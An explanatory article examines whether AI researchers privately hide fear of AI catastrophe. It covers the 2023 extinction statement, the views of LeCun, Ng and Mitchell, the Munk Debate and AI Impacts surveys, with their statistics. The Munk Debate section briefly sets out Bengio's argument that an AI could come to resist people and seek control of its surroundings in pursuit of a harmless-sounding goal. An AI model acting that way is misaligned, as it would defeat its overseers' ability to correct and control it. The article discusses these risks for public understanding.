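# Skeptics who deny that AI researchers widely hide worry about AI catastrophe

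## What it means to say that researchers hide their worry

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether the technology could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They also disagree about what their colleagues think. Some people in and around the field believe that many AI researchers fear such a catastrophe more than they admit in public. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell have replied that most researchers have no such fear, or that people misread the figures offered as proof of it. This second dispute is about what researchers believe and say, so evidence could settle it even if nobody ever learned how dangerous AI is.

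The hidden-worry claim is that many AI researchers fear an AI catastrophe more than they say in public. Jacob Coxon made a version of this claim when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that many senior people "couch their phrasing in the press" but express fear privately, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

The claim is partly about prevalence, the share of researchers who hold a given level of worry, whether or not they voice it. This share depends on where one draws the line. If a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, some readers will call that person worried because the outcome is so bad, while others won't because the person thinks it very probably won't happen. The share also depends on whom one counts. Authors at academic conferences and staff at the companies that build the largest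 models are different groups, so a skeptic may be right about the whole field while an employee is right about one company.

The other part is concealment, a gap between what a researcher believes and what the same researcher says in public. If professors sound calm and engineers turn out to be frightened, nobody is necessarily hiding anything, because the two groups may simply disagree. Concealment also comes in degrees. A researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and tells a reporter only that the risks deserve attention has said nothing false, but has left out most of what the reporter wanted to know.

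Researchers can be worried without sounding worried in public, and the reverse. To simplify, suppose a field has 100 researchers, each of whom is either worried or not, and either sounds worried in public or does not.

| Invented field | Privately worried | Worried and say so | Worried, do not say so | Unworried, sound alarmed | Total who sound alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open worry | 60 | 57 | 3 | 0 | 57 |
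| Small hidden group | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Widespread hidden worry | 60 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| Exaggerated alarm | 10 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 25 |

The hidden-worry claim is true only if worry is common and worried researchers tend to hide it. Only the field with widespread hidden worry meets both conditions. In the field with open worry, worry is common but almost nobody hides it. In the field with a small hidden group, nine out of ten worried researchers hide their worry, but only a tenth of the field is worried.

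A journalist who counted public expressions of alarm would find 25 in both the field where many researchers hide their worry and the field where researchers exaggerate their alarm. The true number of worried researchers is more than double that count in the first field and less than half of it in the second. The journalist could not tell the two fields apart using public statements alone.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

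The best-known attempt to bring private worry into the open is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. In one 22-word sentence, the signers said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had also signed, but LeCun had not. The three had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI.

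The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. It also notes that no leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, had signed. The signatories from outside companies include people who wrote standard textbooks on AI, professors at Chinese universities, and people from other fields, such as climate scientists and a member of the US Congress.

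The short preamble above the sentence bears more directly on concealment than the sentence itself. The organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of AI, and that they hoped to overcome this obstacle. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the remark on the day of release, so it was not added later. The organisers also wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong, that they wanted to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions a person can voice without seeming outlandish.

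Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose in an interview that the letter was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had until then expressed concern only in private. He also called it a common misconception, "even in the A.I. community," that only a handful of people held such fears. He was therefore claiming both that worry was common and that people hid it. Hendrycks had spoken with many of the people involved, and he also headed an organisation that campaigns on the risk. In the quoted remarks, he did not say how many people had kept their worry private.

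The signatures prove only that a good number of eminent researchers were willing, by mid-2023, to sign a sentence about extinction. They can't be used to estimate what share of the field would sign, because the organisers did not draw a sample. They first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then spread to several of the major companies, where some employees signed. Nobody can tell from the list how many people read the sentence and declined, or never saw it.

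A signature also doesn't show how worried the signer was. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about the particular risks could all sign it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could honestly sign it, and so could someone who put it at 40 percent, though the statement would understate the second person's worry.

### Why private belief and public talk can differ

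Social scientists studied this kind of gap long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist, coined the term preference falsification in 1987 for misstating one's preferences under perceived social pressure, and developed the theory in the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Kuran called misstating what one knows or believes knowledge falsification. AI researchers could falsify their preferences by misstating whether they want the whole field to slow down, or their knowledge by misstating how likely they think catastrophe is.

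Kuran distinguished preference falsification from self-censorship, which is only keeping quiet. The distinction matters here because silence is weak evidence of what researchers think. Most work on narrow technical problems, and no reporter ever asks them about extinction. A worried researcher who has never had occasion to say so differs from one who tells an interviewer that the idea of extinction from AI is silly.

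In Kuran's account, people weigh the self-respect they lose by misstating their views against the reputation they may lose by stating them honestly. The risk to reputation falls as more people say the same thing, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will. Suppose that 60 of the 100 invented researchers are worried, and that each will speak only once 20 others have. Nobody starts, and the field sounds calm. If an organiser persuades 20 of the worried researchers to sign a letter on the same day, the other 40 follow. A joint statement with hundreds of names is therefore sensible for someone who believes that researchers are staying silent for this reason.

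A sudden rise in public alarm can also happen because people changed their minds. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had improved quickly in the months before the statement, so a researcher who was calm in 2021 and alarmed in 2023 may not have hidden anything. Kuran also pointed out that after a big shift in public opinion, people who had been content before have a reason to pretend that they were secret dissenters all along. Recollections of having once kept quiet may therefore be unreliable.

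Social pressure can also lead researchers to hide either their worry or their lack of it. A frightened researcher has a motive to sound relaxed where colleagues dismiss the worried as "doomers", while an unworried employee may pretend to share the concern at a company whose staff talk about extinction over lunch.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately thinks. The psychologists Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz introduced the term in 1931. Researchers measure it by asking people for their own view and their guess at everyone else's. When economists did this with about 1,500 young married men in Saudi Arabia, 82 percent supported women working outside the home, and 92 percent underestimated how many other men agreed. Such misjudgments can arise without anyone lying, because people with the more common view rarely mention it.

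Hendrycks's remark about a misconception within the AI community is a claim of pluralistic ignorance. The organisers proposed a remedy in the preamble, where they wrote that they meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the severe risks seriously. Common knowledge, in the usual technical sense, requires that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A public list of names achieves this better than many private conversations do. But a vocal minority could also cause the opposite mistake, leading researchers to overestimate how frightened their colleagues are.

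### Three ways to deny the claim

The simplest denial is that few researchers are worried. Skeptics who argue this can leave open whether those few hide their worry, because hidden worry can't be widespread if few researchers are worried.

A second denial is that the researchers who keep quiet are the unworried ones. On this "quiet majority" view, most researchers are unworried but seldom say so, because they have little reason to write an open letter. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried and all of them speak publicly about it, while only 10 of the 80 unworried ones ever do. The public then hears two worried voices for every unworried one, even though unworried researchers outnumber worried ones four to one. People who believe in a quiet majority and people who believe in hidden worry both claim that public talk misleads and that the silent think otherwise, so both need the same kind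 of evidence.

In the remaining form of denial, skeptics claim that researchers express more alarm in public than they sincerely feel, as in the invented field with exaggerated alarm. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, mentions skeptics who see AI companies' warnings about humanity as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. Critics cited by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI also want regulation that would benefit them as the dominant firms. These motives fit a chief executive much better than a retired professor with nothing to sell, and both kinds of people signed the 2023 statement. Even proof that a company's leaders exaggerate the danger would not show what its engineers believe.

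LeCun, who led Meta's AI research in 2023, comes closest to the view that few researchers are worried. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-course company Coursera, comes closest to the idea of a quiet majority, since he passed on a remark to that effect. Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, leans towards a weaker form of LeCun's view. She objects to the surveys that others cite as proof of widespread worry.

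All three, then, mostly dispute how many researchers are worried, which is different from denying that worried researchers hide it. Someone can think almost no AI researchers are worried and still accept that the few who are speak carefully to reporters.

### What would test concealment

The most direct test would ask the same people the same question twice, once anonymously and once by name, and compare the answers. But people remember their first answer and like to look consistent, so a survey team might instead split a large group at random, promise anonymity to one half and tell the other half that their names will appear beside their answers. If 60 percent of the anonymous half and 25 percent of the named half say they are worried, being named makes some people less willing to say so.

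Survey researchers can use a list experiment to question people who distrust promises of anonymity. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, sensitive one. If the average count is 2.1 in the first half and 2.7 in the second, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed an answer. One would then compare that figure with the share who agree under their own names.

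Both designs compare totals, so they can show only the difference between the number of researchers who hide worry and the number who exaggerate it. Let *W* be the number of privately worried researchers, *H* the number of those who hide their worry, and *E* the number of unworried researchers who sound alarmed. The number who sound alarmed in public is *P* = *W* − *H* + *E*, so *W* − *P* = *H* − *E*. If 15 people hide their worry and 15 others exaggerate, the totals match and the field looks candid, even though 30 people misstate their views. Detecting those 30 would require linking each person's private and public answers.

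An easier approach is to ask AI researchers directly whether they hold back, using an anonymous question such as "Have you ever described the risk to a journalist as lower than you think it is?" This depends on honest self-report, but people promised anonymity have less reason to distort their answers.

An anonymous survey that asks only about the risk can measure how common worry is, but not whether researchers hide it. One example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that the typical respondent to the 2022 edition gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. That figure would be evidence about concealment only if it were compared with what the same respondents say in public, which may well be exactly the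 same.

Testing whether researchers hide their worry requires comparing what they say in the office with what they tell the press. A colleague who has heard both can establish that some people hide their worry, but cannot say how common this is across the field, because they have usually heard only from friends and teammates.

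## What LeCun, Ng and Mitchell said about their colleagues in 2023

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell were all insiders in AI research. LeCun had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and had known Bengio for about as long, and Ng had taught Sam Altman at Stanford. When they described what other researchers believed, they mostly relied on personal acquaintance and gave no counts.

### April and May: LeCun on who is afraid

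In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Bengio signed the letter. LeCun and Ng opposed the pause and explained why in an online talk in April, available as an edited transcript titled *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

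LeCun described the signers as a mixed group. At one extreme, he said, were people who feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would eliminate humanity as soon as somebody switched it on. He thought that "few people really believe in this kind of scenario". He found other signers more reasonable because they worried about false or toxic output and about the power of a few companies.

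LeCun had a narrow scenario in mind, in which people lose control of AI suddenly. A researcher who expects people to lose control gradually, over 30 years, does not believe in that scenario, and neither does one who gives it a 5 percent chance. Many readers would call both researchers worried, so LeCun could be right about the scenario even if worry were common.

Someone in the audience asked why Bengio had signed and LeCun had not. LeCun attributed this to his friend's political opinions, saying that Bengio disliked secret research and distrusted companies that control a technology for profit. In his own explanation, Bengio had written on 5 April that nobody, including the leading experts, could be "absolutely certain" that such tools would never be used in ways "catastrophic to society". This fear is broader than the one LeCun described, but it is not a prediction that AI will kill everyone.

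LeCun went further that spring in a Facebook exchange with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. He wrote that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson pointed to Bengio's statement and to a widely shared video in which Hinton said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun answered that he did not want to speak for him, apparently meaning Bengio, but doubted that he feared a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff, a sudden jump to superhuman ability. "Yuddite" is a pun on the Luddites and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to cause human extinction. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* also recalled LeCun saying that his own views were the same as Hinton's and Aaronson's.

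Hinton left Google at the start of May. He publicly agreed that AI "could figure out how to kill humans" and said it was not clear to him that anyone could solve the problem. By mid-June, Fortune (2023) had reported that Hinton resigned to speak openly and was warning of a "nightmare scenario", while Bengio said the turn AI had taken left him feeling "lost". By then, both had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction.

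LeCun had therefore misjudged Hinton, or at least had an out-of-date picture of him. His own later account suggests the latter. In an interview with The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, he said that Hinton "went through some sort of epiphany about two or three months ago". He explained that Hinton had once thought human-level AI was 50 to 100 years away and now thought it might be 20. If LeCun could miss such a change in a friend of more than 30 years, his impressions of thousands of researchers he had never met deserve less weight.

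In early May LeCun also made his best-known remark on the subject, calling it a "simple fact" that people terrified of AGI are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". This describes terrified people, though it is easily mistaken for a description of builders. If there were 10,000 people building AI models and all of them were terrified, along with a million members of the public, only about 1 in 100 terrified people would build AI, and LeCun's statement would be true. To show that builders are calm, he would have needed the share of builders who are terrified, which he didn't give.

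He made his clearest claim about numbers in another post from around that time, writing that no one was "unconcerned", but that "almost everyone thinks making superhuman AI safe is eminently doable", and that almost no one believed an imperfect job would mean doom. He did not say whom he had asked. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, since a researcher who thinks the problem is solvable can still fear that companies in a hurry won't solve it.

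### June: Ng and the quiet majority

About a week after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, Ng responded in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter (Ng, 2023). He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He then listed commentators who had pushed back, including Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who studies language processing. In Ng's summary, Manning said the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" that is busy building useful software, does not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd", and believes the risks can be mitigated.

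Manning knew a great many researchers, and the picture is plausible. But silence alone can't confirm it, and anyone who counts quiet researchers as unworried without asking them is guessing.

Someone could also hold the belief Ng reported and still worry a good deal. The May statement called for mitigating the risk of extinction, and a person who thinks mitigation is possible could consistently sign it. A researcher might find the safety campaigners shrill and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent.

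Ng acknowledged that this wave of fear, unlike earlier ones, had "buy-in from prominent scientists", and he promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously. One of them was Hinton, and according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, the two agreed that AI researchers should try to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had done. Hinton said that while opinions stayed so diverse, outsiders could "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". He wanted researchers to agree at least on some of the main threats and their urgency, and he thought they should start with whether chatbots understand what they are saying.

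Ng was looking for a consensus, which suggests he did not think the quiet majority already amounted to one. The comparison with climate science also sets a high standard, because climate scientists agreed about a temperature rise they had measured and about its cause, while AI researchers would have to agree on a forecast about machines that nobody has built.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead the call for a pause, before a paying audience in Toronto. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had already interviewed all four speakers for The Hub, where they explained their arguments at greater length than they could on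 stage.

LeCun argued that safety is an engineering problem like any other. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, he said, because nobody had invented it, and the same is true of human-level AI. Engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation, and make them smarter step by step. If they couldn't make the systems safe, they would stop. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans, baboons and chimpanzees have that drive because they evolved in hierarchies, while orangutans, which live alone, don't. He expected well-meaning people to outnumber malicious users and to have more powerful AI.

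Bengio argued that an AI system could become dangerous without a drive to dominate, because surviving and controlling its surroundings would help it achieve almost any goal. It could therefore come to resist people in pursuit of a goal that sounds harmless. On stage, he used LeCun's engineering argument against him, saying that proposing solutions to the safety problem "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed", as quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*. Tegmark disputed the assumption that people would stop in time. He argued that companies, armies and governments that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose to those that do.

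Mitchell, by contrast, argued that current systems have no desires or agency, and that people see a mind in them because the systems use language fluently. Her example was a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots. She found that a person had prompted the model at every stage and carried out the steps. She thought misuse by bad actors was the only plausible route to catastrophe, and expected modern society, with its many layers, to withstand it. She also objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as disinformation and bias. Tegmark replied to both opponents that his side needed to show only that "the risk is not zero percent", whereas LeCun called the risk negligible.

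The two skeptics thus disagreed about how close superhuman AI was. LeCun thought it could come within decades and that engineers would control it, while Mitchell thought it too remote to take seriously. An unworried majority could include both kinds of people, and they would react differently to rapid progress. People who are calm because superhuman AI is far off have a reason to become alarmed as it gets closer, and Bengio said that recent advances had changed his mind in this way. Even LeCun's calm was conditional. He told Griffiths that chatbots of the current type would be "intrinsically unsafe" if developers could scale them up to human level, but he bet that better designs would replace them within five years.

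The speakers said little about what researchers in general believed. Tegmark, who was among the worried, told Griffiths that his pessimism came mostly from how "flippant and dismissive" many researchers, and society at large, had been about the danger, though he added that this was changing. His description supports the skeptics' view that many researchers were not worried, although he thought those researchers were wrong. Mitchell suggested that some people in AI believe their own speculations "too strongly", and that it is "great marketing" to call one's system powerful enough to destroy humanity. Only the first of these motives involves sincere fear, and she did not estimate how common either was.

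Bengio also cited an informal poll. Within days, Karl von Wendt, a writer sympathetic to Bengio's side, mistakenly reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) that Bengio had put the probability of an existential risk at 10 to 50 percent. A commenter who was evidently Bengio corrected him, explaining that the figure was the probability of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. Most of those researchers had little or no exposure to AI safety.

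Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. According to a summary of the recording in Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, the voting application failed during the closing vote, and Griffiths asked for a show of hands, then promised ticket holders a ballot by email. The final tally was 64 percent to 36, and the organisers awarded the win to LeCun and Mitchell for the three-point swing. They did not say how many people returned the emailed ballot. One attendee, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, recalled that the voting page would not load and expected that far fewer people had voted the second time.

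A shift of this size could also occur if both sides were equally persuasive, because, as another commenter there, Robert Wiblin, noted, the larger camp has more people to lose. If 9 percent of each camp had switched sides, the motion would have lost about 6 points and gained about 3, ending at 64 percent.

Even a flawless vote would not be evidence of what AI researchers think. The voters were people in Toronto who had bought tickets, and they were judging whether AI is dangerous. Nobody asked them about researchers' views, which they had no special way of knowing.

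### October: LeCun appeals to the silent

In October, LeCun appealed in a Facebook post to the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* described them as people who believe in the power and reliability of AI, while The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* said the post asked experts who don't believe in extinction threats to speak up. The post drew more than 150 comments, many from well-known researchers. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design powerful AI that is safe, and he compared releasing such systems freely to handing out dangerous weapons. In VentureBeat's account, he argued about the danger but did not address LeCun's claim of a majority.

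LeCun's appeal closely resembles the Center for AI Safety's in May. The Center's organisers believed that worried researchers were keeping quiet and gave them a sentence to sign, while LeCun believed the same of unworried researchers and invited them to post. Neither side could count the silent researchers it was speaking for. The comments under LeCun's post came from people who followed him or Bengio and chose to argue, so they are no more representative than the list of signatures.

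LeCun presumably based his belief on the researchers he knew, who were not a cross-section of the field. Researchers frightened of powerful AI might well have chosen not to work for him at Meta, and worried colleagues may have been reluctant to confide in a man who publicly called people like them "professional scaremongers". If 60 of 100 researchers who know LeCun were worried and one in ten of those told him, he would hear from 6, the same number as if only 10 were worried and six in ten of those told him. He therefore couldn't tell from the number who confided in him whether many researchers were hiding their worry or few were worried.

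Dan Hendrycks, who claimed in May that many researchers had been worried in private, had the opposite sampling problem. Frightened researchers had more reason than relaxed ones to seek out the head of an organisation that campaigns on the risk. LeCun and Hendrycks could both have reported honestly on the people around them and still reached opposite conclusions about the field.

### Ng's charge against the companies, and Hinton's reply

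At the end of October, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, meaning AI that anyone can download and modify, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for damaging laws. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that he particularly opposed proposals to license AI, which he thought would crush innovation, though he supported "thoughtful regulation".

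Ng named no company, and his accusation was about what firms gain from public alarm. A firm can profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold. To show that people were exaggerating their alarm, he would have needed evidence that they were privately less worried than they said.

Hinton replied on X that one "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory" was that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). This is a good answer for Hinton himself, since he had given up a position at a large company and stood to gain nothing from its lobbying, but it doesn't clear the companies. LeCun, who sided with Ng, told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to lock up AI research. By saying "inadvertently", LeCun granted that the two men meant what they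 said. He reserved his accusation of "fear-mongering" for company leaders. Bengio responded to LeCun in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), saying that "he doesn't know — nobody knows" whether AI threatens humanity.

Some of the skeptics' opponents doubted their sincerity in turn. One commenter on the transcript of the April talk wrote that LeCun and Ng were trying to seem like sober experts and not saying what they believed, though another thought they meant it. Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was real or a result of his job at Meta. These suspicions have the same weakness as Ng's, since a motive to distort one's views is not evidence that anyone has done so.

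Hinton's reply to Ng is different because he was describing his own conduct. He said he did not feel free to speak fully about the danger while Google employed him, which is a first-hand report of at least some concealment. The concealment was probably brief, since by LeCun's account Hinton had become alarmed only that spring, and incomplete, since he had called human extinction "not inconceivable" on camera before he resigned. He did not say in his reply that anyone still at Google was holding back.

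## What surveys of AI researchers measured, and Mitchell's objections

In spring 2023, the press widely repeated the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against harmful technology, used the figure in his online talk *The AI Dilemma*. He then co-wrote a *New York Times* article asking readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it see a 10 percent chance of a fatal crash. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) reported that when the journalist Kara Swisher challenged him on the figure, weeks before the *Times* article appeared, he answered, "Don't trust one survey."

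The figure came from the 2022 edition of ESPAI. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, replied. Mitchell questioned the slogan in a newsletter post titled *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?* She pointed out that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Those 81 were half of the 162 people who answered a question about humans losing control of AI. The technology critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted Mitchell's line in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

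Mitchell was right that the slogan stretched the evidence. "Half of AI researchers" meant half of 162 respondents, and the question they answered also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. But Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that 48 percent of the 559 respondents to another question gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome.

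### Why so few people answered each question

AI Impacts never showed most respondents the question that drew 162 answers. To keep the survey short, the organisers assigned many questions at random to a fraction of respondents. Critics often mistook the 162 answers for a sign that most respondents had refused the question. In October 2025 Grace answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, explaining that random assignment makes the smaller group a fair sample of everyone who took the survey.

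Asking a question of only some respondents increases the sampling error. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 162, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so the share among all 738 respondents probably lay between 42 and 58 percent. For the 48 percent of 559 people, the margin is about 4 points. "About half of respondents" was therefore a fair summary, even though in one case that half was only 81 people.

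The Daily Beast complained that only 3 percent of the people contacted had answered the extinction question. The people who didn't answer include two different groups. The organisers randomly chose which respondents would see the question, so leaving the others out can't have biased the result. But the 83 percent who never replied to the survey chose not to, and their opinions may differ from those of the people who did.

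### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, this time inviting about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results. Its publication in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025 removed another of Weiss-Blatt's objections.

Respondents received two kinds of question about catastrophe. Nearly all of them assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to assume that it would exist. Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment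 of the human species".

| Outcome to which respondents gave a probability | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
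| "Future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In the survey in the third row, four times as many people answered the question behind the slogan, and the result was nearly the same. This makes Mitchell's objection about the small number of answers much weaker, but her doubt about extending the result to all AI researchers remains.

Chance could easily explain the apparent contradiction between the second and third rows. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, but different people answered the two questions, and a gap of 4 points is small for groups of this size. The medians exaggerate the gap because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 47 percent of a group say 10 percent or more, the median may be 5, and if 51 percent do, it is at least 10.

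### What a median of 5 percent means

A median is the middle answer when all answers are ranked from lowest to highest, so it doesn't show what share of researchers think a catastrophe is more likely than not. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent, and one of the five thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not. If that researcher had said 10 percent instead of 60, the median would still be 5 percent, but none of the five would think so.

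AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows that the 2022 answers varied widely. About 9 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50 percent or more, up from 3 percent in 2016. Grace reported that 25 percent of the 2022 respondents put the chance at zero.

The 9 percent figure is consistent with LeCun's remark that few people believe in an AI that eliminates humanity, but nearly half of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

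### Whether worried people were more likely to reply

Non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't, is a more serious problem than the number of answers. AI Impacts puts the 2023 response rate at 15 percent. If a share *r* of the people invited reply, and a share *p* of those who reply give an answer of at least 10 percent, the true share among everyone invited lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). It equals the lower limit if none of the people who didn't reply would have given such an answer, and the upper limit if all of them would have.

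The lowest share in the table, 38 percent, gives a lower limit of 0.15 × 0.38, or about 6 percent. The highest, 51 percent, gives an upper limit of 0.15 × 0.51 + 0.85, or about 93 percent. Without further assumptions, almost any result is possible, including the quiet majority that Ng described.

But the extremes require implausibly large differences in response rates. Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited, 150 reply, and 47 percent of those, about 70 people, give at least a 10 percent chance. If only 100 of the 1,000 held that view, 70 percent of them must have replied, compared with 9 percent of everyone else. If 300 held it, about 24 percent of them must have replied, compared with 11 percent of everyone else. A twofold difference is conceivable in a survey on a subject that some people care about intensely, but an eightfold difference is hard to believe when the invitation described the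 topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

AI Impacts also paid respondents, usually $50, and sent reminders to encourage people with little interest in the subject to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few could have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

Its best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's. People with so little interest are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm. Only 10.3 percent of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which AI Impacts takes as a rough upper limit on the proportion of safety specialists.

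This rules out the idea that committed activists produced the median. It is weaker evidence about the share who gave at least 10 percent, because two groups with the same median can differ considerably in that share. Everyone in the uninterested group had still agreed to take the survey, and a researcher who finds talk about the far future silly may well have deleted the email invitation.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who took part in the Munk Debate), was invited to take the survey but ignored the invitation. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that people with less email to answer, who tend to be more junior, would be more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues found that some groups replied less often. Women responded at about 66 percent of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they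 made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, so an excess of junior researchers would not have changed that estimate much.

Weiss-Blatt objected to the organisers as well as the method, because AI Impacts had links to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and took money from funders concerned about extinction. AI Impacts replied that such work was easy to fund, so it had little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias. Neither point rules out unconscious slant in the questions. Publishing the wording and data guards against slant better, since critics can check them, as Mitchell and Weiss-Blatt did.

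### Vague outcomes and unstable numbers

The phrase "extremely bad" could cover many disasters short of extinction. Grace shared this concern and tested it in 2022 by adding explicit questions about extinction and disempowerment. Respondents gave probabilities about as high as before, so they had apparently not been using the phrase for lesser harms. But AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote about other outcomes. The answers therefore support a claim about AI catastrophe in the broad sense, but not a claim specifically about human extinction.

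Other surveys with narrower or slightly different questions have produced lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked about human extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent. In a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences that ESPAI first used, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent.

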